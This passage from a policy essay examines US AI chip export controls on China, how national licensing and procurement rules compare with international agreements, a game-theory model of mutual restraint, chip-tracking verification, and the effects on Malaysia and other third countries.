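Supporters of denying China American chips are right that it can't yet replace them. Chinese companies wouldn't pay a premium for smuggled hardware or sign billion-dollar leases abroad if Huawei could meet their needs. The controls very probably do limit what Chinese developers can train, and the effect should grow as stockpiles run down. But Chinese developers' lag so far is well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. Anthropic can fairly answer that it never claimed leaky controls would produce such a lead, and that renting the chips remained legal for four years.

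After official sales stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least in rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huang and Sacks had warned of this, and it gives some support to the case for selling chips. Yet the demand for smuggled Nvidia chips shows that Chinese developers still rely on them after four years of controls. Huawei also can't win many customers abroad while it is short of memory. Withholding chips therefore seems to do little harm through lost market share for now, though the harm could become large if CXMT learns to make good memory in quantity.

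The rental rule should provide a better test than anything so far. Moonshot may have trained its next model before the licence deadline of 17 February 2027, so the model after that will be more informative. If developers that depended on overseas chips slow down much more than those with their own chips in China, compute is the likely reason, since distillation safeguards affect both groups. If both slow down equally, the safeguards probably matter more. If neither slows down, supporters of denial will have to explain why losing access to the chips made no difference.

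Other data would test the market-share argument. If Beijing allows H200 imports and Chinese companies then cut their orders from Huawei, selling American chips does hold back a competitor. If they buy every chip they can get from both suppliers, the sales mostly give Chinese developers more compute. Huawei's sales outside China would show whether its protected home market is helping it gain influence abroad.

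A reliable count of the chips would make both tests easier to interpret. The Chip Security Act's location checks could replace guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected, and reports from cloud companies on their Chinese customers would replace guesses about how much computing power those customers rent.

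## Can national measures do the work of shared rules?

The chip controls very probably limit what Chinese developers can train, but delaying a Chinese model by nine months doesn't in itself make it safer. People who want shared rules want specific safeguards, such as tests before release or prompt reports of accidents. A government can try to get some of these on its own by attaching conditions to the chips it licenses or the software it buys.

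### Five aims and two instruments

| Aim | What an export licence could secure | What a purchasing rule could secure | Where both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests by foreign buyers who need the chips | Tests of models the government buys | Developers who need neither the chips nor the contract |
| Incident reporting | Reports from licence holders | Reports from suppliers | Accidents inside a rival's laboratories |
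| Security of model weights | Well-guarded data centres abroad | Well-guarded suppliers | The rival's own data centres |
| Human control of weapons | Fewer chips for foreign weapons laboratories | Limits on what a country's own forces buy | The rival's forces |
| Limits on the pace of development | A slower rival | Very little | Developers at home |

American licences for the H200 require a laboratory to test the chips, though the laboratory may check a sample instead of every one. The licences don't require anyone to test the models that buyers train on the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could add that condition, but it would have to trust the buyer's account or send inspectors, and Beijing would have to let them in.

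Procurement rules influence only companies that can win contracts. The Pentagon can make OpenAI submit a model for assessment, but it has no such leverage over DeepSeek, because Congress has told it to remove DeepSeek's models regardless of test results.

A reporting requirement is easier to write into a licence. Companies applying to sell H200s already have to give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places. BIS could also require buyers to report when a model trained on the chips does something dangerous. But the reports would go to Washington, and China's Data Security Law restricts what companies may hand to foreign law enforcement. Washington has had more success at home, where Anthropic promised to report malicious activity when the government restricted its models in June 2026.

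Licences work best for securing model weights, because the seller, the data centre and the US government all want to prevent theft. In October 2024, BIS began letting approved data centres abroad import chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met physical and cyber security standards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips each, with security and reporting conditions. These requirements don't protect weights that a Chinese developer keeps in Beijing, which a thief could misuse anywhere.

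Purchasing rules ought to work well for weapons because governments buy nearly all of them. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a drone that picks its own targets. In 2012 the Pentagon issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without waiting for any other country. But a ministry can also loosen its own rules, and neither the United States nor China can see what the other's weapons software does.

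American chip controls limit the pace of AI development in China, but not in the United States. If American developers are hurrying because of Chinese competition, a bigger lead would allow them to slow down, but Washington would need a domestic law to require it.

### Models that anyone can download

Neither chip controls nor procurement rules can stop an open-weight model from spreading after its release. Anyone can copy Kimi K3 to a server in another country and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A purchasing ban can keep the model out of government offices. Chip controls limit how many customers a company can serve with it, but someone planning a cyberattack may need only a server or two.

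Neither national measures nor a treaty can control a model once it has been openly released, so any rule has to apply before release. Developers in several countries would have to follow a shared rule, whereas a strict American rule achieves little if an equally capable Chinese model comes out a month later.

### Does pressure bring agreement or block it?

Supporters of chip controls often see them as leverage. They argue that China has little reason to accept limits on its developers unless it loses something by refusing, and that Washington can offer chips in return. The Busan truce shows that both governments will trade away export controls, though so far only for concessions on minerals and tariffs. Cold War history suggests that denying technology to a rival doesn't rule out agreements with it. The United States kept computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union through CoCom, and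 still signed arms treaties with it in 1972 and 1987.

This leverage loses value over time. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and that smaller models that don't need the best chips are becoming more useful. American chips will also be worth less to China as its own improve. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, found that the decision to sell H200s to China did not appear to be changing its push to make its own chips.

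Critics of the controls think pressure makes agreement less likely. If Beijing believes that Washington wants to keep China weak, they argue, it will see a proposed limit on AI training as another way to do that, and it will see inspectors as spies. It will also spend heavily on chips that Washington can't withhold.

The record since 2022 doesn't settle the argument. The two governments have talked and made modest promises despite the pressure. The pressure hasn't produced any limit on AI developers, but Washington has apparently never offered to relax chip controls in exchange for one.

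### A game with two governments

A simple game shows what an agreement would need in order to last. Each year, each government either restrains its developers or lets them race. The table gives invented values for each outcome to the two governments, with America's value first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **America races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

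If America and China play only once, both race. America gets 5 instead of 3 by racing if China shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get if both showed restraint.

Repeating the game every year can change this. Suppose each government values a payoff next year at 80% of the same payoff this year, and will race forever once it catches the other cheating. A government that cheats gains 2 this year. If caught, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later year, a loss worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8 today. If monitoring has a chance p of catching a cheat each year, the expected loss is 8p. Mutual restraint holds when this is more than the gain of 2, which requires p to be above 1/4.

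Detection is useless without punishment, because a side caught cheating would still receive 5 a year. Mild punishment can also fail, even when detection is certain. If the other side races for one year and then forgives, the penalty has a present value of only 1.6, so cheating is still the better choice.

The required chance of detection also depends on how much governments care about the future. If they value next year 60% as much as this one, perhaps because they doubt the deal will survive, the chance of detection has to exceed two-thirds.

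Suppose China loses 1 a year under chip controls. If Washington keeps the controls in place whatever China does, China loses that 1 whether or not it cheats, so its incentive to cheat doesn't change. If Washington lifts them while China complies and restores them after a violation, China loses 3 a year instead of 2 if it is caught, and the required chance of detection falls from 1/4 to 1/6. Controls therefore help to enforce an agreement only if Washington is willing to lift them. This is awkward for Amodei, who wants both a safety deal and strict controls, though he has other reasons for wanting the controls.

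The game leaves out a lot. Companies and armed forces may cheat without their government's knowledge, and other countries may catch up. Monitors can also make mistakes. If they wrongly report cheating in one year out of twenty, and each report ends the agreement, about 40% of agreements will collapse within ten years even if nobody cheats.

The biggest omission is that a country might win outright by cheating. If a year of secret racing gave one country an overwhelming lead, the other couldn't punish it afterwards, so monitoring would have to catch violations within weeks. But if both governments believed that racing was likely to end in disaster for everyone, the payoff from cheating would fall below 5 and they would need much less monitoring.

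### Using chips to check an agreement

Large training runs need thousands of chips, which are easier to find than software. Some of the tools that would help BIS catch smugglers could also help inspectors check a limit on training.

The Chip Security Act would require periodic location checks on exported AI chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the options with two colleagues at CSET. They compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software, and several methods in which a chip helps establish its own location. Only in-person inspections and "ping-based" checks met their standards. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in all of the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated.

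A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back. The chip is therefore at most 500 kilometres away, so it could be in the Malaysian state of Johor but not in Shanghai. A slow answer proves less, because a busy network also causes delays. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key, or a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Johor to answer for it.

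The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to journalists' questions about his account.

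*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, objects that a location check can't show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for a Chinese one. To verify compliance with an agreement, governments would also need to count the chips and find out what they were being used for.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that important chip factories register with a central verifier. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips made with the number in declared data centres, and install cameras in those centres to check that nobody added or removed chips. If factories had registered a million chips and data centres declared 900,000, someone would have to explain the other 100,000.

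A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go much further by having inspectors monitor chip use continuously. It notes that nuclear inspectors already use round-the-clock surveillance. The treaty would also allow limits on how fast chips exchange data. Chips training a large model together must share results constantly, but running a finished model requires far less sharing, so slow connections can prevent large training runs without shutting down existing services.

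Data centres could report much of this themselves. A joint agreement would need figures for every large customer, including OpenAI and Google, not only for the Chinese companies that the November 2026 rule covers. American companies might resist showing their figures to Chinese inspectors.

Any count of the chips in China would start with a large gap, because nobody knows how many smugglers have brought in. Beijing would have to declare hardware that was exported to China in violation of American law. Huawei's chips would need separate checks.

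### Why China distrusts American tracking

Beijing has good reasons to be wary of a location check run by an American company. The check could reveal where China keeps its most important computers. In 2025, US Representative Bill Foster also planned a bill that would direct regulators to write rules preventing unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported. To a Chinese official, such rules would let Washington shut down a data centre in Shanghai. American authorities had also secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

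A jointly run system would be easier to accept. Inspectors from both countries could examine the design, and Chinese and American chips could carry the same feature. An American law that covers only American chips may instead give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei, whose chips American checks cannot locate.

### Countries that had no vote

Companies in other countries may need Washington's permission because of where they are, who owns them or whom they serve, and it isn't always clear which companies need it. According to Mondaq, after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, it took a year to clarify that the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had stayed in force.

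These countries' governments had no formal say in the November rule. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department used its powers under the 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice-and-comment process. Morrison Foerster notes that anyone can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

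Singapore responded by offering help. It said it did not condone companies that used their ties to the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Within about a week, it was working with Washington on a mechanism to help enforce the American controls, according to The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026).

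In Brazil, the rule could affect private data centres and the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer, according to Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (2026). *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reported that President Lula's government said little except that it was assessing the impact.

The Gulf states had already made their own deals. The Emirati company G42 cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. European governments had more success objecting together. The European Commission protested that the AI Diffusion Rule would cap chip sales to seventeen EU members, and the Trump administration dropped the rule, though American chipmakers' complaints probably influenced that decision more.

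### Malaysia

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment its government approved. The United States was the largest foreign investor overall, at about 60 billion ringgit, compared with around 38 billion each from China and Singapore.

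Malaysia was already helping Washington before the November rule. In July 2025, it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips. The threat of new controls still disrupted financing for its planned data centres. On 13 November 2026, three days before BIS announced the rule, bankers said about half of the financing deals had stopped (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

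On 18 November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres to comply and said he would ask Washington how the licences worked. He also said he had not yet seen evidence that tenants in Malaysia had re-exported chips illegally. On 24 November, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, three of them listed under Malaysia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the trade ministry then had the government's investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven. The ministry did this even though American law doesn't bind the Malaysian government.

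On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). "We have no other choice," he said, if Malaysia wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. But he refused any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market. The American condition seems to come from separate negotiations, since the November rule concerns chips going into Malaysian data centres.

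Washington therefore got quick help with enforcement from Malaysia, which depends on US chips and investment. But it did not persuade Malaysia to side with it against China, and Malaysia has joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The pressure also has not produced a common standard for testing models or reporting accidents, because Washington didn't ask for one.

A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in South-East Asia might never materialise. He gave no data, and operators may find other customers. If he is right, Malaysia will have suffered much of the harm from a dispute between two other countries.

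### Which lasts longer?

Companies in Malaysia also have to guess how long the rule will last, because the United States and China have both often dropped or suspended their measures since the start of 2025.

| Measure | Introduced | Dropped, loosened or suspended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| US presumption against licensing chips like the H200 for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | Over 3 years |
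| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | November 2025 | About a year |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Licence requirement that stopped H20 sales | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | October 2025 | November 2025 | A month |
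| US limits on foreign access to two Anthropic models | June 2026 | Within weeks | A few weeks |

Five of the seven measures in the table lasted less than six months. The table makes national measures look less stable than they are, because it leaves out those that survived. The United States has kept its best chips from China since 2022, and the purchasing ban on Huawei, which Congress wrote into law, dates from 2019.

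Treaties take much longer to make than national measures. Serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention began in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. If negotiations on an AI treaty began now and took as long, it would take effect in 2043. Enforcement can also be weak. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history. The chemical convention does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining.

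Governments that expect AI to change the world within a few years can't wait until 2043. Washington and Beijing could move faster by agreeing on the same limits and each writing them into national law. Laws passed by Congress and China's legislature would be harder to undo than licensing policies set by BIS or MOFCOM, but each country would still need a way to check that the other was obeying its own law.
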